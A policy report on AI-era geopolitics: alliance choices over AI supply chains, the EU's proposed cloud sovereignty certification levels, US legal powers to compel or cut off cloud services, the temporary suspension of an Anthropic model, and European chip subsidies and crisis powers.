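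**The UAE** has moved closer to the United States without giving up its trade with China. G42, its main AI company, cut back its Chinese ties, including its use of Huawei equipment, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. American chip licences followed. The UAE has since joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes as an effort against unauthorised transfers. At the June summit, it took part in the first three-way economic dialogue with the United States and Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). G42's shift is good evidence that the United States can get a partner to drop Chinese suppliers in a sensitive field. But G42 made that shift for American investment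 and chips, more than a year before Pax Silica existed, and few countries can expect a similar reward.

**Malaysia** was not among the 24 signatories in June. It is reportedly building separate AI systems on American and Chinese technology. In May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national system that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks almost immediately. Two months later Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips. Keeping the systems separate makes it easier to meet American security conditions while preserving an alternative if the United States changes its terms. That alternative may be modest, since Huawei has few chips to spare. A ban on joining both frameworks would not affect such hedging, because a country can buy from both powers without joining either group.

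**Taiwan** makes nearly all the leading AI chips, but it attended the Pax Silica launch only as an observer. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China objects when they sign agreements with it as one. Its observer status does little to weaken export controls, because the foreign direct product rule already lets Washington restrict what TSMC makes. It matters more for security of supply. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off advanced chips to every member, and the declaration does not oblige members to share what they have.

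### Whether exclusivity makes controls hold

The American case for exclusivity is based on trust. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an official who found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner while joining an initiative that China had designed to promote "a competing vision for AI". Partners may receive sensitive technology and intelligence about front companies, and a government with obligations to both sides could leak them. Requiring a choice also makes membership worth more. A country that can get the benefits of Pax Silica whatever it does has little reason to take on the costs of enforcing American rules.

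*A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes China's case against blocs. It argues that cutting China out of supply chains raises costs and deprives foreign companies of a large market. It also cites a CSIS finding that many middle powers are "joining everything" in the debate over AI rules. Membership in the two frameworks offers little support for that finding, since together they had more than fifty members in August and only one was known to belong to both. Countries may still hedge in other ways, as Malaysia does.

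Whether an ultimatum helps the United States depends on how much hedging countries already cooperate. Suppose that each gives a fraction *h* of the help that a fully committed partner would give. After an ultimatum, a share *q* of them choose the United States and cooperate fully, while the rest stop cooperating. If the countries are equally important, the ultimatum pays only when

*q* > *h*

With ten such countries and *h* at 0.6, the United States starts with the equivalent of six full partners. It gains if seven choose its side and loses if only five do. For minerals, *h* is probably high, because a country can sell ore to both powers. For enforcing chip controls, *h* may be much lower, because smugglers can use whichever data centre or port the authorities neglect.

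American officials could raise *q* by offering partners more. They now ask partners to give up an alternative without guaranteeing supply in return, and the terms for buying chips keep changing. On the day of the June summit, Indian media reported that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, was seeking American assurances against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs". India is a member of Pax Silica, so even members worry about depending on the American framework.

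A country's formal alignment is also a poor predictor of whether chips are smuggled through it. Megaspeed, the cloud company in the alleged smuggling scheme, is based in Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica that was not known to belong to WAICO. Washington can target this risk more precisely through export licences, which allow it to refuse chips to a suspect buyer or demand inspections without making the buyer's government leave an organisation. Forcing Kazakhstan to choose between the two groups would put mineral supplies at risk without closing the smuggling routes through Southeast Asia.

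## Sovereign cloud and the EU's proposed rules

In June 2026 the EU signed the American-led Pax Silica Declaration, and the European Commission proposed a law to make European governments less dependent on American cloud companies. The proposal is now before the European Parliament and the Council. According to its introduction, three foreign hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered since. These figures cover the cloud market rather than AI compute, but a ministry that wants to run a large AI model will often rent the capacity from the same few companies.

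A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed so that a foreign state cannot compel access to it or interrupt it. Companies also use the phrase to sell services that meet only part of this definition.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

Claims about cloud sovereignty can refer to any of four things:

- location, meaning the country where the data sits
- law, meaning which governments can give the provider binding orders
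- operation, meaning who runs the service, installs updates and holds the administrators' passwords
- supply, meaning who makes the hardware and software.

A service can do well on one criterion and badly on another. American law still applies to data stored in Frankfurt if a company in Seattle can retrieve it, and a French company can run a data centre on software that only Microsoft knows how to repair.

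Three kinds of cloud service illustrate the differences. The first is a hyperscaler's European region, a group of data centres that keeps customers' data in Europe. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, goes further than most because it has its own German company and staff who live in the EU, and Amazon says it can keep running without a connection to the rest of the company's network. The second is a European joint venture that runs American software, such as Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, which offers Microsoft's services from French data centres. The third is a European provider that rents out Nvidia chips, such as OVHcloud or Scaleway.

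| | Hyperscaler's European region | Joint venture with US software | European provider with Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider outside US jurisdiction | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| European operator | Sometimes, under an American owner | Yes | Yes |
| Non-US software | No | No | Partly |
| Non-US AI chips | No | No | No |

European cloud providers that do business abroad can still come within the reach of foreign courts. In 2025 an Ontario judge upheld an order for OVHcloud to give Canadian police customer data from servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. OVHcloud has a Canadian subsidiary, and the judge thought its business in Canada brought it under the court's jurisdiction. An American court could reason similarly about a European provider with a large American business.

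### US orders to hand over data

The CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators had a warrant for them, but in 2016 an appeals court held that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress then passed the Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

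Under the US CLOUD Act, investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read the content of messages stored on European servers, and the provider can challenge it. However, the act's own procedure for objecting that disclosure would break foreign law covers only the laws of countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom and Australia. The EU began negotiating an agreement in 2019 but had not concluded one by the end of 2025. Under EU data protection law, a foreign court order is not normally sufficient reason to transfer personal data, so a provider can face conflicting legal duties.

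In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. Amazon says that since 2020 it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. These statements suggest that orders for such data are rare, though American law can forbid companies from revealing some national security requests.

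Encryption offers some protection, because a provider can hand over only encrypted data if the customer alone holds the key. This works well for storage, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing with it. "Confidential computing" reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the chip. The customer must then trust the chip's maker, which for AI is usually Nvidia. Encryption also does not protect against loss of service.

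### How a service can be cut off

American sanctions law threatens continuity of service more directly than the CLOUD Act does. The president can forbid American companies to provide services to a named person or organisation, and no judge has to approve the order first.

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The statement does not make clear whether Microsoft or the court closed the account.

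The case therefore shows that American sanctions can cause an official in the Netherlands to lose an ordinary work tool, regardless of who cuts off access, but it does not show that Washington shut down an international court's services. In response, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company, and confirmed the decision that autumn.

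EU law can have the same effect on companies outside the EU. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, to comply with EU sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Microsoft has promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use. This might give customers time to move elsewhere, but the company would still have to obey a valid order during the case unless a judge suspended the order.

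How quickly a cut-off would disrupt service depends on the type of cloud offer. A hyperscaler might have to close its European region to a customer immediately. A joint venture could keep running its existing software but would lose security updates, so its service would become less secure as attackers found new flaws. A European provider with Nvidia chips could continue for longer, but would have difficulty getting replacement chips and new versions of Nvidia's software.

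### The suspension of Fable 5

European complaints about dependence on American technology now include the loss of Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic. The company released it on 9 June 2026 with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

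Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

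The interruption lasted less than three weeks and did not come from a dispute with Europe. But the order treated citizens of allied countries the same as citizens of China, and it took effect without notice. It is good evidence that Washington can withdraw a commercial AI model from its partners within hours, but not that it wants to. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports a similar intervention in which OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

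In Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology regulation, said Europeans had "always known, but never really felt" their dependence. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) concluded that the kill switch was no longer hypothetical. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* (2026).

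Researchers quoted by The Decoder disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with Fable and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments, backed by credible trade threats. The threats would probably matter more than the contracts, since Anthropic obeyed the order immediately despite disagreeing with it.

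A sovereign cloud alone would not have kept Fable available. Anthropic also sold the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and had to restore access there too. A European operator is safe from this kind of withdrawal only if it holds a copy of the model's trained parameters, as it can with an open-weight model. The best open-weight model is Chinese and slightly behind the leading closed models.

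### The fight over certification

The EU has tried since 2019 to agree on a common security certificate for cloud services, the EUCS. Its drafters at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later added sovereignty conditions. To be certified at the highest level, a provider would have had to be headquartered in the EU and free from foreign control. France, Italy and Spain supported the idea. The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and others feared that it would shut out good services and provoke the United States. A March 2024 draft dropped the conditions and mainly required providers to disclose where they stored data and which laws applied to them. European companies including Airbus, Orange and OVHcloud protested. As of June 2026, the EU had not adopted the certificate.

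France already had its own certification scheme, SecNumCloud, run by the national cybersecurity agency. Since 2022 it has required providers to be headquartered in the EU. It also limits each non-EU shareholder to 24% of the provider's capital and voting rights, and all of them together to 39%. These limits address which country's law binds the provider, but they do not require European software. S3NS, a Thales company that runs Google's cloud software, obtained the certificate in December 2025. S3NS would not qualify if Google owned it, but Google can remain its most important supplier.

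The dispute arose partly because one certificate had to cover both security against hackers and exposure to foreign law. A hyperscaler with excellent defences against hackers may still have to obey an American court, while a small European provider that is free of American law may be easier to hack.

In October 2025 the Commission tried another method for its own purchases. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which it wrote for a tender worth up to €180 million, scores a service on eight objectives and adds the results:

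total score = sum of (weight × share of the available points)

Supply chain counts for 20% of the total score, strategic control, operation and technology for 15% each, law, data and security for 10% each, and environmental sustainability for 5%. A service with no marks for law and full marks for everything else would score 90%, even if a foreign state could order its provider to hand over all the data it holds. To prevent this, the framework sets a minimum level for each objective on a scale from 0 to 4, so the protection depends more on those minimums than on the total score.

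### Four assurance levels

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of 3 June 2026 uses no averages. It has four levels of assurance, and a service must meet every condition of a level to reach it. The proposal came in a package with Chips Act 2.0, a plan for the European chip industry, and also contains measures to speed up data centre construction. The conditions stand in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026):

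| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
| Staff | No general rule | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Provider under foreign control | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Only from approved countries | Not allowed |
| Foreign software | Allowed | Allowed with controls | Allowed with controls | No foreign control over its development |
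| Foreign hardware | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Even at level 1, the lowest, the provider must have a company in the EU and keep its equipment there. Customers' data must stay there unless the buyer asks otherwise. A foreign-controlled provider must also show that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so level 1 probably excludes Chinese providers, but American ones can reach it.

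Level 2 is the hardest to interpret. A foreign-controlled provider must show that it has prevented foreign access to customers' data, foreign interruption of the service and forced compliance with foreign sanctions. Under a strict reading, no subsidiary of an American company could show this, because its parent must obey American law. A more lenient auditor might accept encryption with customer-held keys, a separate European company and a plan for running the service without its parent. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, subject to rules on independence.

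The authority in the country of the provider's main European office would then decide whether to recognise the service. Microsoft and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Irish officials could decide on their services for the whole EU. To prevent lax decisions, other countries' authorities would have 60 days to object, and the Commission could settle any dispute.

At level 3, the Commission could approve "associated" countries, whose companies could then apply. To be approved, a country must have suitable data protection and open its own market and public contracts to EU providers. It must have no measures that could force a provider to interrupt its service or apply sanctions that European law does not recognise, and it must not impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies". On a plain reading, the United States fails because of its sanctions powers, and the Fable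 order also makes the last condition hard for it to meet.

The three kinds of offer would probably end up at different levels. A hyperscaler's European region should reach level 1, and the hyperscaler would argue for level 2. A joint venture under European control could reach level 3 if it kept foreign engineers out of its support work, but not level 4, since Microsoft or Google would still control the software's development. A European provider with its own or open-source software could reach level 4 for ordinary computing.

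The proposed rules cover software but not hardware, and they leave unclear which category includes the drivers and other programs that Nvidia writes and maintains and that its chips need to run. If this software counts as part of the cloud service, no service that uses Nvidia chips can reach level 4. If it counts as part of the hardware, a service could hold the EU's highest certificate while depending on one American company for all its AI compute.

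### What public bodies would have to buy

Within a year of the act taking effect, each member state would have to assess which public activities matter for "public order". These could include defence, policing, justice and border control, and public services in sectors such as energy and health. Officials would weigh the sensitivity of the data and the harm that foreign access or an interruption could cause, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity. The Commission could overrule them if it found the level inappropriate. A body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1.

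Buyers could depart from the rules if no recognised service offered a reasonable alternative, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The first exception could matter a great deal for AI, because an agency can argue that no comparable European service exists if only American companies have enough advanced chips for a job.

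For innovative cloud services and AI systems, buyers would also have to reward a bidder's contribution to European industry. The proposal suggests awarding at most 15 of 120 points for this. If a European bidder earned all 15 and an American bidder earned 4, the American bid would still win if it scored more than 11 points higher on everything else. Under the proposal, this criterion must not be "decisive", which is hard to reconcile with its purpose, because it can help European bidders only if it sometimes changes the result.

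None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament and the Council must both agree on a text. In November 2026, members of the Parliament called for the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies, as Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reports. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026) expects the sovereignty levels to be a main point of conflict in the negotiations. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks whether the Commission can maintain its resolve. If the act took effect at the start of 2028, the first assessments would be due a year later, and some bodies could keep their current provider until about 2030.

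### Too harsh on American companies, or too lenient

Most of the organisations that call the proposal discriminatory are from outside the EU, according to the European Parliament's November briefing. They worry about losing access to the European market. Euronews' *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026) calls the act "intrusive market engineering".

The objection has some force at levels 3 and 4, where an American provider could have better security than its European competitors and still lose the contract because of its owner. The United States is somewhat milder with its own classified contracts, which foreign-owned companies can win if they accept limits on their owners' influence, an arrangement similar to the EU's level 2. But the proposal excludes companies because of what their governments can order them to do, and the ICC and Fable cases show that such orders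 are a real possibility.

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, Irion (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. About 70% of public sector activities would fall under level 1, where American companies can compete freely, and level 2 leaves room for their "sovereign" offers too. Irion also warns that the levels could act as a ceiling, so that a city that wanted a level 3 service for its schools might be unable to insist on one if the state had not linked schools to public order.

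A rough calculation supports this view. Suppose governments put a third of the remaining 30% of activities at level 3 or 4. American companies would then lose access to 10% of public sector activities. If governments buy a fifth of all cloud services and spend evenly across activities, that is 2% of the market. Only the 70% comes from the report, and the other inputs are assumptions. The loss could be larger, because defence and health may cost more than the average and the Commission expects banks and other regulated companies to copy the public rules. But even if it were several times larger, the three hyperscalers would keep most of the European market.

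The two complaints are compatible, because the act could be harsh on American companies in a few sensitive contracts and change little elsewhere. Irion would drop the public order test or define it broadly, and would add critical hardware to the assessment. The first change is legally risky. The proposal relies on an exception for measures necessary to protect public order in the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement, which the EU and the United States have both joined. The more ordinary the services that the EU reserves for European companies, the harder it is to justify using that exception.

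Including hardware in the criteria would make the levels more accurate for AI, but no European company makes a substitute for Nvidia's leading chips. A strict hardware rule would therefore leave agencies with no certified AI service or force them to rely on the exceptions. A duty to disclose dependence on foreign chips and keep spare capacity would be easier to meet.

The Commission's power to approve associated countries could weaken the act further. Irion notes that the Commission could use this power after the act passes, and wants it to consult the public and publish its reasoning before doing so. The US government could press for approval in trade talks, and approval would open level 3 to American hyperscalers without any change to the law.

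## European chip subsidies and emergency supply powers

The EU's proposed cloud rules do not cover hardware. Its chip policy is meant to reduce dependence on foreign chips through subsidies for factories and design, and through powers to redirect supplies in a shortage.

### Self-supply and indispensability

A state can protect itself against losing its chip supply in two ways. Self-supply means making more of the chips it needs at home. Indispensability means making something that other states need and can't soon replace, so that they hesitate to cut it off. A simple formula shows the difference:

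expected loss = probability of a cut-off × damage if it happens

Making more of its own chips reduces the damage Europe would suffer if foreign supplies were cut off. Supplying something that other countries cannot do without, such as ASML's machines, makes a cut-off less likely, but only if it would be the choice of a government that depends on Europe. An earthquake in Taiwan, for example, would stop TSMC's deliveries to Europe however badly TSMC needed ASML.

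The EU is already close to indispensable in lithography, but for AI chips it would have to build most of the supply chain. In September 2025 all 27 member states signed a declaration calling for a reliable supply of chips for critical sectors and leadership in "critical control points" of the global industry, according to *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a review for the European Parliament. *Chips Act 2.0* (2025), a paper by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, also calls for a Europe that is indispensable as well as resilient.

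### The 2023 Chips Act

The EU adopted its first Chips Act in September 2023, after shortages during the pandemic had halted car production. The act has three pillars:

- The Chips for Europe Initiative funds research, a shared design platform, finance for start-ups, and pilot lines, which are small production lines for testing new processes.
- The security-of-supply rules help member states to subsidise "first-of-a-kind" factories, meaning plants that bring something new to the EU.
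- The monitoring and crisis rules let the European Commission collect information and, in a declared crisis, tell subsidised plants which orders to fill first.

The Commission presented the act as a €43 billion plan, a figure that combined public and private money up to 2030. About €3.3 billion, or 8%, was to come from the EU budget. National governments were to pay for most of the factory subsidies, so the plan depended on countries such as Germany that could afford them.

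The EU aimed to make 20% of the world's chips by value in 2030, about twice its share at the time. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in 2025 that the strategy was "very unlikely to be sufficient". It cited the Commission's own forecast that the EU's share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. Counting funding more broadly, the auditors expected €86 billion by 2030, with the Commission responsible for just 5%. The world's leading chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023.

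The auditors also found that factory approvals were slow and that the crisis powers were not ready to use. At the time of the audit, the Commission had approved four of 13 potential first-of-a-kind plants. Lotito reports that by the end of November 2025 the Commission had approved aid for 11 projects worth more than €32 billion, and that annual investment was about five times its earlier level.

Even so, a model in the Commission's evaluation projects that EU manufacturing capacity will grow by 38% by 2030, about as fast as the world's, which would leave the EU's share at about 8%. To reach 20% instead, the EU would have to multiply its capacity by:

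(20 ÷ 8) × 1.38 ≈ 3.5

The 8% forecast counts factory capacity, while the auditors' 11.7% forecast counts revenue across the whole industry, including design and equipment. The European Commission's *Framework of measures for strengthening the Union’s semiconductor ecosystem* (2026) puts the EU's current share below 10%, but counts only the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU. By that measure, the sale of another ASML machine raises Europe's share, while a chip from a Taiwanese-owned plant in Germany does not. A single target for market share is therefore a poor guide to whether Europe could get chips in a crisis.

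AI makes the 20% target even harder to reach. AI-related chips will make up over 70% of the world market by 2030, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). If Europe sold none of these, it would need two-thirds of the rest of the market to reach 20% overall.

### Magdeburg and Dresden

The two largest German projects of this period show how little a subsidy's size says about its value for AI:

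| | Intel in Magdeburg | TSMC and partners in Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Planned investment | Over €30 billion | Over €10 billion |
| Public support | €9.9 billion promised | €5 billion approved |
| Planned products | Intel's most advanced processors | 28- to 12-nanometre chips for cars and industry |
| Outcome | Postponed in 2024, cancelled in July 2025 | Production due to start in 2027 |

TSMC owns 70% of the Dresden venture, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. The plant should be useful to European carmakers, which need large numbers of controllers and sensors. Its finest process fits roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, about a seventh as many as the process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even SMIC, under American sanctions, makes denser chips. The plant could make some of the supporting chips that a server can't ship without, but not a competitive AI processor.

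Intel's Magdeburg plant would have had the technology to make AI chips, but it probably would not have made many, because Intel's own AI processors had sold poorly and few large designers had chosen Intel as their foundry. When Intel cancelled the project, its chief executive said the company had invested too much, too soon, without adequate demand. Europe lost a chance to make advanced processors. However, the plant would also have belonged to an American company and needed memory from abroad, so it probably would not have given Europe an independent source of AI compute.

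Intel already makes processors with EUV machines at Leixlip in Ireland. Europe can therefore host advanced production without controlling the manufacturer or having any say over what it makes.

### Chips Act 2.0

In June 2026, alongside its cloud rules, the Commission proposed to replace the 2023 law with Chips Act 2.0, which focuses much more on who will buy European chips. The Commission had found in its evaluation that new plants might stand partly idle without coordinated demand.

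A plant's fixed costs make that expensive. Suppose that a €20 billion factory can process 40,000 wafers a month and must recover its cost in five years:

cost per wafer = €4 billion a year ÷ wafers processed a year

This is about €8,300 a wafer at full use and €20,800 at 40% use, before materials, wages and power. A subsidy can pay for the building, but a plant that cannot attract orders will need more public money every year.

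The Chips Act 2.0 proposal sets aside about €70 million for a platform on which companies share supply-chain data, but no sum for new factories. Most of the money would have to come from national governments, private investors and the EU's 2028–2034 budget. That budget is still under negotiation, so it is not yet clear whether the new act will have more funding than the old one. Brans (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 Puts Demand at Center of Europe's Semiconductor Strategy*, notes that the biggest funding questions remain open. In November the chip industry was still asking for ring-fenced money (ESIA, *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034*, 2026).

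The Commission's top priority would be an open foundry at one or more sites in the EU, which would make chips for any customer. It would combine advanced manufacturing with packaging, and its intended products include AI chips. The Commission envisages pilot production between 2030 and 2033, so the foundry would add nothing to European AI compute this decade.

The proposal would extend the shared design platform and let some design work qualify as first-of-a-kind. It would also continue the Chips Fund, whose investment arm had put €116 million into 31 companies, an average of under €4 million each. That is enough for a start-up to begin a design, but developing an advanced AI processor can cost hundreds of millions. The evaluation did not check whether these companies grew faster than those the fund had turned down.

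Chipmakers and large users would meet in a "demand forum" to discuss future needs and could design chips together. Public buyers of critical infrastructure could ask bidders to declare where their chips came from and favour a more secure supply, but that preference would have to be "ancillary and non-decisive". If risks persisted, the Commission could make these declarations compulsory for particular systems. As under the cloud proposal, a buyer could opt out if it had no reasonable alternative, as with Nvidia's chips, or if costs were disproportionate. It could presume they were if the cost difference exceeded 25%.

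The European Commission's broad definition of a "domestic" company also weakens the preference. It includes companies from countries that have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have signed it, but China has not. On a plain reading, Nvidia and TSMC would count as domestic. The proposal therefore does more to steer buyers away from Chinese chips than towards European ones, though strategic projects would have stricter rules on participation.

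The evidence for these measures is thin. Lotito notes that only seven companies answered the evaluation's survey of industrial chip users. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first impact assessment in January 2026, asking among other things what level of sovereignty the EU wanted for each type of chip. It accepted a revised version in March, but still found too little analysis of the risk of spending the money badly.

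The proposal would also speed up permitting by limiting it to 12 months. The Commission calculates that the EU's permitting and design phases take 7.5 months longer than those of its main competitors. If each year of delay adds 5% to a project's cost, those 7.5 months add about 3.1%, or €625 million for a €20 billion factory. Faster permits would help, but they can't make up for the missing subsidies or customers.

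The Chips Act 2.0 proposal is not yet law. The Parliament's industry committee is handling it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), and negotiations with the Council have not yet produced a text. The industry broadly supports the proposal. SEMI Europe's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) calls it a good starting point, while Finnish technology companies say in Evertiq's *Europe’s Chips Act 2.0 must start with demand* (2026) that its success depends on where the money goes and who decides.

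### Powers over orders and contracts

The new proposal would largely keep the crisis powers of 2023. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors, EU wants to secure its place in global market* links it to the Nexperia dispute of late 2025, which forced some European companies to suspend production.

Before a crisis, the Commission could demand information from chip companies that do not take part in the data-sharing platform. It could also label a sector "risk-prone" and, if companies ignored its recommendations, require them to hold stocks or find a second supplier. The proposal names data centres as one of the exposed sectors. For AI chips, however, the second supplier would often be another American designer that uses TSMC.

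The stronger powers need a formal crisis. Chips must be in such short supply that critical sectors, such as energy, health or defence, cannot get or repair essential products, with serious effects on how they function. The Commission would propose declaring a crisis, and the member states would decide by qualified majority. A declaration could last up to 12 months, with extensions. The Commission could then do three things:

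- require companies across the supply chain to report their capacity and bottlenecks
- order certain plants to make crisis-relevant products ahead of other work, at a fair price
- buy chips on behalf of member states that ask it to, or finance production in return for priority access.

A priority order would override a plant's existing contracts, and other customers could not claim damages for the delays. The Commission could impose one only as a last resort, after hearing from the company. It could not order something the plant was unable to make, or impose an unreasonable economic burden. Companies that disobeyed would face periodic penalties.

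These orders could apply to plants with EU recognition, strategic projects, and other chip companies that had accepted the condition in return for public support. They could also apply to an EU company that had received a similar order from a foreign government, which would let the Commission respond if, for example, the US government told a chipmaker to serve American customers first. Companies seeking EU recognition would have to give an assurance that no such foreign obligation would stop them from obeying the Commission.

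The emergency powers could be valuable for car chips once the Dresden plant is running. They would do little for AI compute, because the Commission cannot order the plant to make an Nvidia processor and has no authority over TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Joint purchasing could secure chips from foreign suppliers, but only if they were willing and legally able to sell.

### Rapidus and the American subsidies

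Japan is trying to build a foundry like the EU's proposed open foundry. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022, is developing a 2-nanometre process with IBM at a plant in Hokkaido. Eight Japanese companies initially invested ¥7.3 billion, while the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by late 2025 and planned to raise this to roughly ¥2.9 trillion, or $19 billion, by the 2027 financial year. Rapidus made working test transistors in July 2025 and aimed for mass production in 2027. The test transistors show that the process can work, but not that Rapidus can make large chips at good yields or find enough customers.

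The United States has had clearer results. Its CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, and in 2025 Congress raised a separate tax credit for qualifying investment from 25% to 35%. TSMC received a grant of up to $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. The first plant began making 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia presented a wafer of Blackwell AI chips made there. The finished wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

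Subsidies don't explain all of this. TSMC pledged to invest another $100 billion in the United States in March 2025, when President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. It also had American customers for its chips, including Nvidia and Apple, and a new European foundry would lack customers like these.

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already awarded into shares. Ownership gives taxpayers a share of any profit, but it does not by itself give Intel a better process or more customers. It also gives Washington a financial interest in one competitor in an industry it regulates.

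### Whether subsidies buy security of supply

The case for subsidies is that a chipmaker does not count its customers' losses when it decides where to build, so it may choose the cheapest place even if a cut-off there would stop factories across Europe. With a subsidy, the public pays in advance to limit those losses, much as it would pay an insurance premium.

The €5 billion subsidy for the Dresden plant works out to €250 million a year over 20 years, ignoring interest. If a serious shortage has a 5% chance of happening in any year, the plant must prevent €5 billion of damage in a shortage to justify the subsidy. At 1%, it must prevent €25 billion. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage cost carmakers worldwide $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Lost revenue overstates the damage, and one plant could prevent only a small part of it, but at least the €5 billion threshold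 is plausible for car chips.

A European foundry would be much weaker insurance for AI chips. It would still need high-bandwidth memory from South Korea or the United States, and probably an American chip design. It would almost certainly use American chipmaking tools, which would bring its advanced chips under the foreign direct product rule. The foundry would help if a war or earthquake closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan, as long as the other supplies kept arriving, but it would offer far less protection if Washington cut off supplies.

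Scale is also a problem, because an advanced foundry needs tens of billions of euros at the start and similar investment for each new generation. If the EU paid for only one generation, it would soon own a plant suited to outdated AI chips. The same money would go further in fields where Europe is already strong, such as lithography, optics and packaging tools. That would make the EU more indispensable to the chip industry, but it would not supply European data centres with AI chips.

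Partners can also use subsidies to bid against one another. Suppose a company needs €3 billion of support to build a plant in any of three partner states. If their competing offers raise the subsidy to €8 billion, the extra €5 billion produces no more chips. Germany's offer for Intel's Magdeburg plant rose from €6.8 billion to €9.9 billion, although Intel also enlarged the project and cited higher costs. EU state aid rules restrain such bidding between member states, but no comparable rule binds the EU, Japan and the United States.

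The partners could save money by dividing the work, since a plant in Arizona or Hokkaido also makes Europe less dependent on Taiwan. But this would protect Europe only if the American and Japanese governments let the chips leave during a shortage. Recent American export rules and the sudden suspension of Fable 5 give European governments a reason to pay for some duplication.

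## AI data centres in Europe and the chips they run on

At least until the proposed European foundry opens, Europe's AI data centres will run on imported chips, nearly all of them American designs. A bloc that owns its data centres can still decide by law who may use them, and the installed chips will keep working if deliveries stop. But it needs foreign consent to replace those chips or add more.

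### AI factories

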